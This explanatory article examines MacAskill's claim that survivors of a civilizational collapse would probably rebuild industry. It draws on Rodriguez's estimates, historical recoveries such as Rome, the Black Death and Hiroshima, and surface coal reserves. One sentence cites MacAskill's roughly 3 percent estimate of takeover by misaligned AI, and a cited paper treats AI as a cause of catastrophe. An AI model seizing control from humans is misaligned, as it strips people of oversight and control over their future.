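# Would Humanity Rebuild After a Collapse of Civilization? MacAskill's Recovery Argument

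## What does MacAskill claim, and what counts as recovery?

A collapse of civilization is an event in which some people survive but the world loses the ability to run most industrial technology. Researchers disagree about how likely such an event is, and about whether survivors would regain industry within some centuries or humanity would live without it until the species died out. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, takes up the second question in chapter 6 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers. He argues that survivors would probably rebuild, and that the most worrying obstacle would be a lack of easily mined fossil fuels.

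The chapter supports the book's wider thesis, longtermism. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he helped found, MacAskill defined longtermism as the claim that making humanity's distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". His case has three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that the conclusion does not follow, since one could say the same of philosophers without making them a key priority. MacAskill also distinguishes his thesis from strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is the top priority. He said in Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022) that he thinks the strong view is more likely true than false, but the book defends only the weaker one.

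### Extinction, collapse and unrecovered collapse

In a collapse of civilization, people survive but lose industrial technology, either temporarily or permanently. The collapse is unrecovered if humanity dies out without ever regaining that technology. Longtermists count both extinction and unrecovered collapse as existential catastrophes, events that permanently destroy most of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is a poor definition because humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. What matters is the future that humanity loses, and it can lose most of that future while people are still alive.

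MacAskill cares so much whether a collapse ends because humanity could have a long future. By the figure he gave Clearer Thinking, a typical mammal species in humanity's position might have 700,000 years left. A collapse that people reversed after 1,000 years would take up about 0.14 percent of that time, while a permanent one would take up all the rest. The difference is smaller if humanity has little time left anyway. MacAskill grants that there may be some yearly risk of extinction that no society can remove. If that risk were 0.1 percent, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand years, and a few lost centuries would be a large part of that.

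In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone, as Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* recounts. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the second removes all later generations. Many people at first think it is between peace and the first war. Scott Alexander explains Parfit's reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Parfit's ranking also depends on the surviving 1 percent doing well afterwards. If they never rebuilt, the first war would cause much of the same loss as the second.

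How bad an unrecovered collapse would be also depends on ethics. Plant points out that the people of the far future are hypothetical, and that many philosophers see no loss in failing to create happy people. On that view, extinction is far less bad than MacAskill supposes. The objection applies less to an unrecovered collapse, because people would still be born after it and would lead poorer lives than they might have. But it still applies in part, because the people born into a world without industry would be different individuals from those born into a rebuilt one, so it is hard to name anyone made worse off by the failure to rebuild. MacAskill replies that a world of happier people is better even if it is better for nobody in particular.

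### Three definitions of collapse

MacAskill says civilization has collapsed when society can no longer make most industrial and post-industrial technology. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher whose probability estimates feature heavily in this debate, defines collapse as nearly all critical systems being down for more than six months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause catastrophe, defines it as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, including its organization and institutions as well as its technology. This last definition has no numerical threshold, and anyone who applies it has to name the functions that matter, measure their loss and say what would count as restoring them.

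These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose power grids failed worldwide and nearly everything stopped for eight months until engineers restored the grids. Rodriguez would call this a collapse, but MacAskill would not if the engineers and their factories had kept the ability to make what was needed. The Sienickis' answer would depend on whether eight months counts as persistent. Rodriguez's definition therefore includes some relatively easy recoveries that MacAskill's excludes, and that alone should make an estimate of recovery higher under Rodriguez's definition.

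Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how long a collapse lasts from whether anyone can reverse it. Societies might stay poor for many centuries and still be able to recover, so failure to recover by some date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Pessimists who claim that it is permanent need to explain why recovery would remain impossible. This helps to explain why MacAskill worries about fuel in particular. Survivors can relearn lost skills and regrow a population over a few hundred years, but coal takes millions of years to form.

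The paper's notation guards against another confusion. The Sienickis write *Q*<sub>civ</sub> for the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of civilizational capacity, given some hazardous process *F*:

*Q*<sub>civ</sub> = 1 − P(permanent loss | *F*)

MacAskill asks how likely recovery is once civilization has collapsed, whereas *Q*<sub>civ</sub> starts from a hazardous process that may not cause a collapse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one hazardous process in ten leads to collapse and that survivors fail to reverse one collapse in five. Then 2 percent of hazardous processes end in permanent loss, so *Q*<sub>civ</sub> is 98 percent, but the chance of recovery after a collapse is only 80 percent. Answering MacAskill's question with the 98 percent figure would make the outlook seem much safer than it is.

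Recovery here means a return to industrial technology at roughly today's level. The Sienickis require less in one respect, since a recovered society needs only enough capacity for a viable human future and need not recreate present technologies or institutions. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* describes the most ambitious longtermists as hoping for descendants living around billions of stars, which would take much more than a return to the present. A society could also regain all its lost technology but have far worse rulers than today's, which is one reason for the later comparison with AI lock-in.

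### The argument of chapter 6

MacAskill's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Past societies and cities have recovered from severe shocks.
2. Almost any catastrophe would leave some people alive.
3. The survivors would still have domesticated crops, many tools and buildings, and books.
4. With these they would probably bring back industry, unless the easily reached fossil fuels had gone.
5. So a collapse would probably be temporary, provided that enough of those fuels remained.

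To support the claim about survivors, MacAskill goes through the main threats. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he finds it hard to see how even extreme climate change could lead directly to collapse, because farming would suffer less in temperate regions than in the tropics and frozen land further north would thaw. On nuclear war, What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, a long online supplement, cite an estimate by Rodriguez that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people, not counting deaths from famine. Some climate models predict a severe nuclear winter, and others much milder cooling. MacAskill considers Australia and New Zealand the most likely refuges, partly because they produce so much food. Australia produces about six times as many calories per person as its people consume, and New Zealand about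 four times as many, though these totals include animal feed and exports. Engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss, and Astral Codex Ten reports that MacAskill admits to playing down biological weapons to avoid giving anyone ideas.

If 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC by MacAskill's simplified estimate (4 million people in 10,000 BC, growing at 0.04 percent a year). The people of 2500 BC and their descendants built everything that followed, so a population of that size does not prevent progress. MacAskill reports a good objection from Matthew van der Merwe, a fellow researcher. MacAskill was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now. Likewise, a society that developed with a small population is in a different position from the remnant of a large one, whose skills and supply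 lines all depend on billions of other people.

Survivors would have things that nobody had in 2500 BC. About two-thirds of the three billion rural people in developing countries live on small farms, in some 475 million households, so many people know how to farm. Countries without a defensive alliance with a nuclear power, such as Mexico and Indonesia, together have at least 230,000 libraries. Buildings would be less dependable, since modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years. If survivors took three generations to reorganize, they would find much of it in poor repair.

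The step from these supplies to industry is the least certain. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill concedes that nobody knows whether or when other civilizations would have industrialized without European influence. By 1500, the Americas had had agriculture for thousands of years and were nowhere near industrializing. He replies that people after a collapse would very likely still have written knowledge of industrial processes, and so would face fewer barriers than the first industrializers did. On the fuel condition, Clover (2022), in a review also titled *What We Owe the Future*, accepts the case for cutting carbon emissions but expects many readers to find it absurd, or at least too abstract, to do so partly for the sake of re-industrialization after a collapse.

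MacAskill's notes to the chapter give no percentage for the chance of recovery. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he brought up rebuilding himself, as one of several reasons to favor clean energy. He imagined a second catastrophe, after a first recovery had used up the remaining fossil fuels, and said of rebuilding without them, "I think, again, we probably could do". He called fuel the thing that "most gives me pause" about recovery. He presumably thinks a first recovery, with those fuels still available, is more likely, but he doesn't say by how much. He did give a number for another risk in the same interview, putting the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at something like 3 percent.

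One recovery would not settle the matter either, because a first collapse would be evidence about the odds of a second. In MacAskill's example, someone has 90 percent confidence in a model of the world on which the chance of collapse in the century after reaching today's technology is 1 percent, and 10 percent confidence in a model on which it is 40 percent. The overall chance of collapse is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 5 percent. If civilization does collapse, then by Bayes' theorem the person's confidence in the second model should rise to 82 percent, and the chance of another collapse after recovery becomes about 33 percent. With more realistic starting beliefs, the shift would be smaller.

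### Rome, the Black Death and Hiroshima

Rome is the historical case closest to a real collapse, and the least encouraging. Following the historian Ian Morris, MacAskill puts the city's peak population at about one million, between AD 1 and 200, though he warns that ancient demography is very uncertain. Rome did not pass one million again until the 1930s, more than seventeen centuries after that peak. One city's population is a crude measure of recovery, and Europe had industrialized well before Rome regained its earlier size. But Europe could also draw on the learning of societies that had not collapsed. MacAskill's notes to the next chapter quote the political scientist Ahmet Kuru, who says that between the eighth and twelfth centuries the largest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. After a worldwide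 collapse, survivors would have no intact society elsewhere to learn from.

The Black Death killed somewhere between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but it did no comparable damage to Europe's development. Wages more than doubled over the next century. One explanation, which What We Owe The Future takes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, is that the survivors had more land each, so labor became more valuable relative to land, and employers had more reason to invest and innovate. This is good evidence that a society can lose much of its population and keep its technology. It applies poorly to a modern economy, where survivors would also have more land each but would have to staff chip plants and refineries as well. The plague also left tools and buildings standing, which a nuclear war would not.

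Hiroshima shows the opposite kind of shock, physical destruction within a country that still functioned. Estimates of the city's population before the bomb range from 255,000 to 343,000. Ten years later, in 1955, it was 357,000, higher than any of those estimates. According to MacAskill, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, some areas had power within a day, the Bank of Japan, 380 meters from the point below the explosion, reopened within two days, and a streetcar line ran within three.

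In endnote 6.38, MacAskill says that he chose these examples for their speed. Photographs from months and even years later show large parts of the city in ruins. Some of the services that returned quickly had been outside the blast radius, and most ran at reduced capacity. Fire had destroyed most of the bank's account records, so its staff paid out withdrawals on trust. The figure for 1955 still stands, but the first days are much weaker evidence than the main text suggests. Hiroshima could also draw on the rest of Japan for food, materials and new residents, while the world as a whole has no outside population to draw on.

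MacAskill's argument has to cover the loss of 99 percent of the population, which is a very long extrapolation from any shock in recorded history. On one popular estimate, Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10 percent of the people then alive, the largest share for any war, and the Second World War killed 2.6 percent. World output has fallen in only a handful of years since 1960 and, on World Bank figures, has always passed its previous peak within two years.

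A better parallel for survivors without outside help may be Tasmania, which MacAskill mentions in a note on how shrinking populations lose knowledge. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. In the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account, the Tasmanians had until then been as well equipped as people on the mainland. Over the following millennia they lost their complex tools. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, and fishing eventually disappeared too. The Tasmanians had no neighbors from whom they could relearn these skills. They also had no writing to preserve their knowledge, whereas survivors of a modern collapse would.

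## How likely are survivors to rebuild industry?

The most detailed estimates of recovery come from two studies by Luisa Rodriguez, who had funding from the Forethought Foundation and guidance from MacAskill. She asks in one whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out within about a generation, and in the other whether their descendants would regain industry before a natural disaster drove humanity extinct.

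### Would anyone survive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez works through three catastrophes of increasing severity.

| Deaths | Survivors | Example | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Pandemic | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear war | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
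| 99.99% | 800,000 | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Ruined infrastructure, worse nuclear winter | "Fairly unlikely" |

She doubts that the pandemic would bring down civilization everywhere. A commenter on the study went further and called a collapse in that case nonsensical. If half of all people died, the survivors would each have twice as much stored food and could keep working the best half of the farmland and oil wells.

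If food, water and power systems did fail, people would at first live on what remained in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book on rebuilding civilization. She estimates that the supplies would last billions of people several months to a year. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she gave a much lower figure for grain, at most a couple of weeks if half the population had died. On either figure, a great many survivors would starve or die fighting over food. She expects the fighting to subside once the supplies could feed everyone left, perhaps 10 to 100 million people in the pandemic case. The world's many small farmers could already feed themselves, and others would have time to learn to farm.

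More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for millennia, because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved this and similar expeditions, and found nearly all of it, though someone who has read about a seal's breathing hole may still be unable to catch a seal.

Her main reason for optimism is that so few people need to survive. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 could repopulate the planet, so humanity dies out only if every group fails. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 8 million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, then

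P(extinction) = 0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the probability is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or 45 percent. With eight groups of a million it is 92 percent. Rodriguez finds a 99 percent failure rate implausible for groups that large. For a group of 100,000 in her worst case she would go no higher than 80 percent. Eight such groups would then have a 17 percent chance of all dying out.

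The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose that the 800 groups live in clusters of ten, and that all the groups in a cluster survive or die together. There are then only 80 independent chances of survival, and the probability of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to 45 percent. A danger common to all the groups would matter even more. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that conditions kill every group, and that otherwise each group has a 98 percent chance of dying out. Any one group still has a 99 percent chance of dying out, as before, but the probability of extinction is now about 50 percent.

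Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures would be too optimistic if the fates of different survivor groups were correlated. A nuclear winter would affect every group, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatized or distrustful to cooperate. But she expects distance and poor transport to keep most droughts and epidemics local. Even a nuclear winter would be uneven, with cooling of 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. She would worry more if all the survivors were in one region, such as part of Australia.

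Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She made these judgments quickly. She reports spending one to two hours on the risk from violent conflict after the pandemic, and about an hour on natural shocks in the worst case. In one sentence about that case she calls extinction "fairly likely", but she says the opposite in both her summary and her final verdict.

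### From farming back to industry

In her study of rebuilding, Rodriguez assumes that the survivors' descendants have lost farming as well as industry. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it. After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, within about 5,000 years of one another. Whether industry would return is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain.

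To make an estimate from this single case, she treats industrialization as an event with a constant chance of happening each year. Her baseline assumes that if history ran many times, about half of the runs would have industrialized by now. She takes this to mean an average wait of 10,000 years after the start of farming, with a 90 percent range of 500 to 30,000 years. An even chance of industry within 10,000 years implies an average nearer 14,000, so her baseline is slightly optimistic. In her pessimistic case, only one run in ten would have industrialized as early as ours did, and the average wait is 90,000 years.

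She then estimates how fast the second attempt would go relative to the first, where a factor of 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and culture | 5 | 10 |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Product** | **2.7** | **90** |

Rodriguez puts the overall speed-up at roughly 3 to 90 times, which is the product of the factors, though a note to the study calls it their sum. Dividing the average waits by this speed-up gives 100 to 3,700 years in the baseline case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

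Survivors would have both advantages and disadvantages in resources, and these partly cancel out. Miners have already taken most of the sulfur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to make sulfuric acid from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. But they could salvage metal and machine parts. For example, they could find a precise metal screw thread in an abandoned workshop, whereas the first one took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to produce. Fuel is a larger problem, discussed in the next section.

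Aversion to technology gets a small factor because it would have to be universal to prevent industry from being rebuilt. If one group of survivors wanted machines, the others' refusal would not stop that group. Rodriguez also doubts that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban for centuries without advanced weapons and surveillance.

Rodriguez attributes most of the speed-up to institutions and culture. She argues that customs and political forms often outlast tools, and that medieval Europe would have developed much faster if it had understood the scientific method. She calls this estimate very speculative. Survivors could also learn the scientific method from a book, so part of this factor may belong under knowledge, to which she gives a factor of only 1.1 to 2. That seems low given her belief that a lack of ideas has historically held back growth more than a lack of resources.

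One commenter on the draft thought 200 years would be enough to rebuild. In this view, earlier societies took so long because they had to invent each machine without knowing whether it was possible. Survivors would know that aircraft can be built, and their rulers would have good reason to pay for them.

Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) reaches an estimate between these two by adding up how long each stage took historically. He allows about 2,000 years to go from foraging to settled farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industrialize. His total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These times assume that conditions are good and that each step happens. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the environment survives in reasonable shape, but he is quite uncertain about industry.

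### The odds of recovery

Rodriguez turns recovery times into probabilities by comparing them with how long humanity could expect to survive natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. She doesn't print a formula, but her results fit a race between two events, each with a constant chance per year. If *T* is the expected time to recovery and *E* the expected time to natural extinction, then

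P(recovery) = *E* / (*E* + *T*)

She calculates her headline range of 97 to 99.99 percent with an *E* of 870,000 years. At the slow end of the pessimistic case, a threefold speed-up cuts *T* from 90,000 to 30,000 years, so the probability is 870,000 / (870,000 + 30,000), or about 97 percent. At the fast end of the baseline case, *T* is 111 years and the probability is 99.99 percent.

The first two rows below are Rodriguez's own results. The last two were recalculated without the institutions factor, so the speed-up ranges from 0.54 to 9.

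| Wait before any speed-up | Factors | *E* = 870,000 years | *E* = 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | All five | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| 90,000 years | All five | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
| 10,000 years | Without institutions | 98–99.9% | 43–93% |
| 90,000 years | Without institutions | 84–99% | 8–58% |

If natural risk is as low as 1 in 870,000 a year, the probability of recovery without her most speculative factor is still at least 84 percent, even with every other factor at its lowest value. If the risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, that minimum drops to 8 percent.

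That 8 percent is much too pessimistic, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper bound on natural risk. Both values of *E* come from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which Rodriguez quotes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of lasting that long with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would be less than one in a million. The three researchers think the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. With that figure, the lowest values in the bottom two rows become 83 and 34 percent. The bound of 1 in 870,000 uses the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*.

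The formula is also too optimistic because it includes only natural dangers, while survivors might inherit nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. It also assumes that recovery will happen given enough time, ignoring anything that would permanently prevent it. A 10 percent chance of such a barrier would reduce the 97 percent to 87 percent, however quickly people could rebuild without it.

### Would a hotter world allow farming?

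Rodriguez now believes that such a barrier may exist. She wrote the rebuilding study in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later as an incomplete draft, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. In the 2021 interview with Wiblin and Harris, her best guess was still that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. In a note added on publication, she said she now thought technological stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was extreme warming, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

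Her own evidence supports the worry. If people in several regions began to farm because the climate had become mild and stable, their descendants might fail to start farming in a harsh and unstable one.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies collapse, argues that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord take climate change too lightly. His *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) cites research suggesting that most people have lived for millennia in places with an average annual temperature of around 13°C. He gives an 18 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause at least 4.5°C of warming. Warming of more than 6°C would produce temperatures that no hominid has experienced. Kemp grants that cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions less likely, but warns that natural feedbacks could still produce extreme heat.

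MacAskill replies that farming would remain possible somewhere. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, the major food crops die at 40 to 50°C. With fifteen degrees of warming, parts of the tropics would pass those limits for some of the year, but North America, Europe and China would not. This is a good answer to the claim that all farming would end, but a weaker one to Rodriguez, because a crop can survive the heat and still yield too little to support cities. Survivors couldn't wait for cooler weather either. MacAskill's best guess is that the warming would be about as large after ten thousand years as at the start.

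### Lost skills

Small populations tend to lose skills, as the Tasmanians did. Researchers call this the Tasmania effect. Joseph Henrich compares teaching to photocopying because most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher, and the next generation can learn from them. A small population may have no such pupils, so the skill declines over time.

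Rodriguez expects survivors of a collapse to lose skills, especially those that are hard to learn from books. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Working examples may not help much. Builders mostly lost the use of concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome.

She replies that neither the islanders nor the Romans had libraries like ours. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. These books would help most if recovery is quick. Over several thousand years, people would have to keep recopying them, including those on subjects they couldn't yet use.

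A growing population would also reverse the effect. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that humanity could recover from a 90 percent loss in about 240 years if it grew as fast as early farming societies did. That would require growth of about 1 percent a year. At MacAskill's long-run average of 0.04 percent, the same recovery would take about 5,800 years. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland and some knowledge of germs would presumably grow faster than that average, but 240 years looks optimistic.

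### Was the industrial revolution luck?

Industry began only once, but that may not mean it needed rare conditions. Rodriguez points out that trade already linked much of the world by the eighteenth century. Once Britain had industrialized, others could copy it, so a second independent start was unlikely even if industry comes easily. Civilizations isolated from one another would be a better test of how easily industry begins.

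The Americas before 1500 come close to a test of whether societies industrialize independently. MacAskill concedes that they were far from industry, and in the notes to *What We Owe The Future* he suggests that societies there may have been in a different equilibrium that did not lead to it. But Europe had not industrialized by 1500 either, and because of the conquest that followed, we can't know whether the Americas would have industrialized on their own.

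Some historians think that other societies came close to industrializing. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had movable-type printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, and its iron output rose sharply. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the Song dynasty fell. Historians who stress growing markets regard such failures as bad luck, which implies that industry would probably return after a collapse. Others believe that Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. One version traces the high wages to the Black Death, although the plague also struck countries that did not industrialize first.

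Rodriguez allows for luck in her pessimistic case by assuming that only one in ten possible histories would have industrialized so early. She accepts that the true odds could be worse, since we can infer little about an event's probability from a single occurrence. MacAskill answers that survivors would have written knowledge of industrial processes. That helps most if the main obstacle was invention, and less if it was a lack of cheap energy or of a society willing to invest in machines.

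### Belfield and Kemp

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, agrees with MacAskill in his own chapter, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" (2023). In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's chapter, Belfield summarized his conclusion that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction and that an unrecoverable collapse is also unlikely. His support is only partly independent, because Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with him for her rebuilding study and MacAskill cites Belfield's chapter.

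Kemp is gloomier. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he concludes that a collapse today would probably last a long time and be more dire than any before it. His publisher, Penguin, summarizes his view of past collapses as "usually a blessing for most of the population", who escaped unequal and oppressive states. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of the book, adds that the usual horror stories come from the rich, who had the most to lose. But a region that grew one crop and traded for everything else could suffer badly when trade stopped. Far more of the world now depends on distant suppliers, which is a good reason to expect the next collapse to be worse.

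Kemp's conclusion is compatible with much of Rodriguez's. If survivors took 3,000 years to regain industry, Kemp could fairly call the collapse long-lasting, and Rodriguez would count the return of industry as a recovery.

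## Could industry return once the easy fossil fuels are gone?

Rodriguez's recovery times assume that survivors could find enough energy to run industry again. Some scientists in the mid-twentieth century thought they couldn't, because the first industrial civilization would have used up what a second one would need to get started. In 1954 the geochemist Harrison Brown wrote in *The Challenge of Man's Future* that if a catastrophe stopped machine civilization, "it will probably never again come into existence".

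Brown pointed out that early people could pick up copper and coal from the ground and reach oil with shallow wells. By the 1950s, miners had to follow seams deep underground and extract metal from very poor ores, which required complex machines that only an industrial society could make. Brown expected that a society that lost these machines would be unable to rebuild industry and would live by farming, with almost no metal and only wood and water for power.

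Ten years later the astronomer Fred Hoyle made the same claim without the "probably". In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964, quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*), he wrote that once coal, oil and rich ores had gone, no species could return to advanced technology. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, and he thought the same was true on other planets.

Both men were probably too pessimistic about metals. Mining moves metal without destroying it, and a ruined city contains a lot of steel and copper that is purer than any ore. Survivors would still need heat to melt and reshape the metal, and they would lose some of it to rust. But burning coal uses it up, so MacAskill's worry is narrower than Brown's and concerns only fuel.

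### Why coal mattered

Before coal, people got nearly all their heat from plants, so the amount of land limited how much heat they could have. Historians call this the photosynthetic constraint. According to Campop (2024), a Cambridge population-history site, a hectare receives over 50,000 gigajoules (GJ) of sunlight a year, and plants turn only 0.1 percent of it into plant matter. That leaves about 50 GJ a year for food, animal feed and firewood together, and a well-fed adult eats about 4 GJ a year.

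Coal gave Britain heat without taking land from farming. Ironmakers replaced charcoal with coke, which is coal baked to remove its impurities. Coal also fueled the steam engines that pumped water out of mines and later drove mills. According to *Wood to Coal*, the firm of Boulton and Watt built almost 500 of these engines.

Rodriguez drew on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. In a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, Dartnell considered whether anyone could industrialize without this fuel. In the part reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he asks whether inventors would have had the chance to test early engines, which wasted most of their energy, without readily mined coal. Engineers needed that practice before they could build the more precise internal combustion engine.

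Heat is the harder problem. Dartnell, quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, points out that people need high temperatures to smelt metal, make glass and fertilizer, and roast the ingredients of concrete. Even rich countries still find coal hard to replace for these uses. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill attributes about 9 percent of emissions to the parts of the steel and cement industries that are difficult to decarbonize. Hydrogen might eventually replace coal, but survivors could hardly start with it.

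### How much surface coal is left?

MacAskill's figures look reassuring. In 2010, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 EJ, slightly more than the 7,400 EJ the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, holds about 24 EJ, more than half of the 44 EJ that, by his figures, the world used from 1800 to 1850.

People used far more than 44 EJ of energy over those fifty years. About a billion people were alive in 1800, and if each ate only 2 GJ a year, food alone would come to 100 EJ over the period. The 44 EJ figure presumably covers coal and leaves out food and firewood, but it is still a fair benchmark for a coal mine.

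The other comparison is out of date. Coal supplied a record 166 EJ in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Stanford Understand Energy's *Understand Coal* attributes 60 percent of world production to underground mines, which leaves 40 percent, or about 66 EJ a year, for surface mines. At that rate, the 400 EJ by which surface coal exceeded the 1800–1980 total would have been mined by about 2016, six years before MacAskill's book came out.

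The table below estimates how long the rest would last. The first row uses a lower share for surface mines, based on Global Energy Monitor's *Still Digging 2026* (2026), which found that they make up over a third of operating capacity. The last row shows the case in which all coal mined from 2026 onward comes from the surface.

| Surface share of coal | Use per year | Left at end of 2025 | Years remaining |
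|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 55 EJ | 7,000 EJ | 126 |
| 40% | 66 EJ | 6,800 EJ | 102 |
| 40% to 2025, then all | 166 EJ | 6,800 EJ | 41 |

These estimates are rough because they apply the 2025 rate to every year since 2010 and treat surface and underground coal as equal by weight, though surface coal often contains less energy per tonne. Reserves also include only coal that companies could mine profitably, so the total changes with prices and technology. A constant rate is reasonable for the next few years. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts demand at a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025 and forecasts 8.94 billion for 2026, while Global Energy Monitor reports that new mining capacity fell to a decade low.

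If civilization collapsed in the next few decades, it would leave a lot of surface coal, around 150 times the 44 EJ, but survivors might not be able to use it. China produces 51 percent of the world's coal from 13 percent of the world's proved reserves, while the United States produces 6 percent from 21 percent. At those rates, American reserves would last about fourteen times as long as Chinese ones, and survivors in China could not count on ships to bring them American coal. Australia, one of MacAskill's likely refuges, has good coal of its own. The North Antelope Rochelle mine produces about 66 million tons a year. At that rate, if a tonne holds about 20 GJ, the mine would use up its 24 EJ in roughly twenty years.

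Surface coal can also lie under a great deal of rock, since companies typically go underground only for seams more than 200 feet down. They strip the rock away with enormous machines. Survivors with shovels would need seams that reach the surface or pits that someone had already opened. EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2024* lists 3,740 million short tons of recoverable surface coal in Colorado, but only 18 million of them are at working mines. Lignite, the poorest common coal, is only 25 to 35 percent carbon, so people must dig and carry much more of it for the same heat, and it doesn't make good coke.

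### Charcoal, water and wind

Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialize without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Electricity would be the easier part. In the passages quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagines survivors attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, and later building dams and electric railways.

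Survivors couldn't rely on old solar panels indefinitely. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) quotes Dartnell's estimate that a panel's output falls by about 1 percent a year, so that inherited panels would be useless after a few generations. At that rate, a panel would still produce over a third of its original output after a century, though other parts might fail sooner. Making new panels requires much the same processes as making computer chips.

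Dartnell considers using mirrors to focus sunlight for high temperatures, but they depend on the weather and could hardly run a blast furnace. He concludes that people would have to burn something, which could be wood. Brazilian ironmakers already turn fast-growing eucalyptus into charcoal, which heats the furnace and supplies the carbon needed to turn iron ore into metal. About half of Brazil's charcoal comes from simple brick ovens, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. These ovens are highly polluting and often burn wood from native forests, but survivors could build them.

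Ackerman (1990) explains that charcoal crumbles under the weight of the ore in furnaces above a certain size, so the largest furnaces need coke. Survivors could build many small furnaces instead, with some loss of efficiency. Brazil kept using charcoal because, unlike Britain, it had plenty of wood and little suitable coal.

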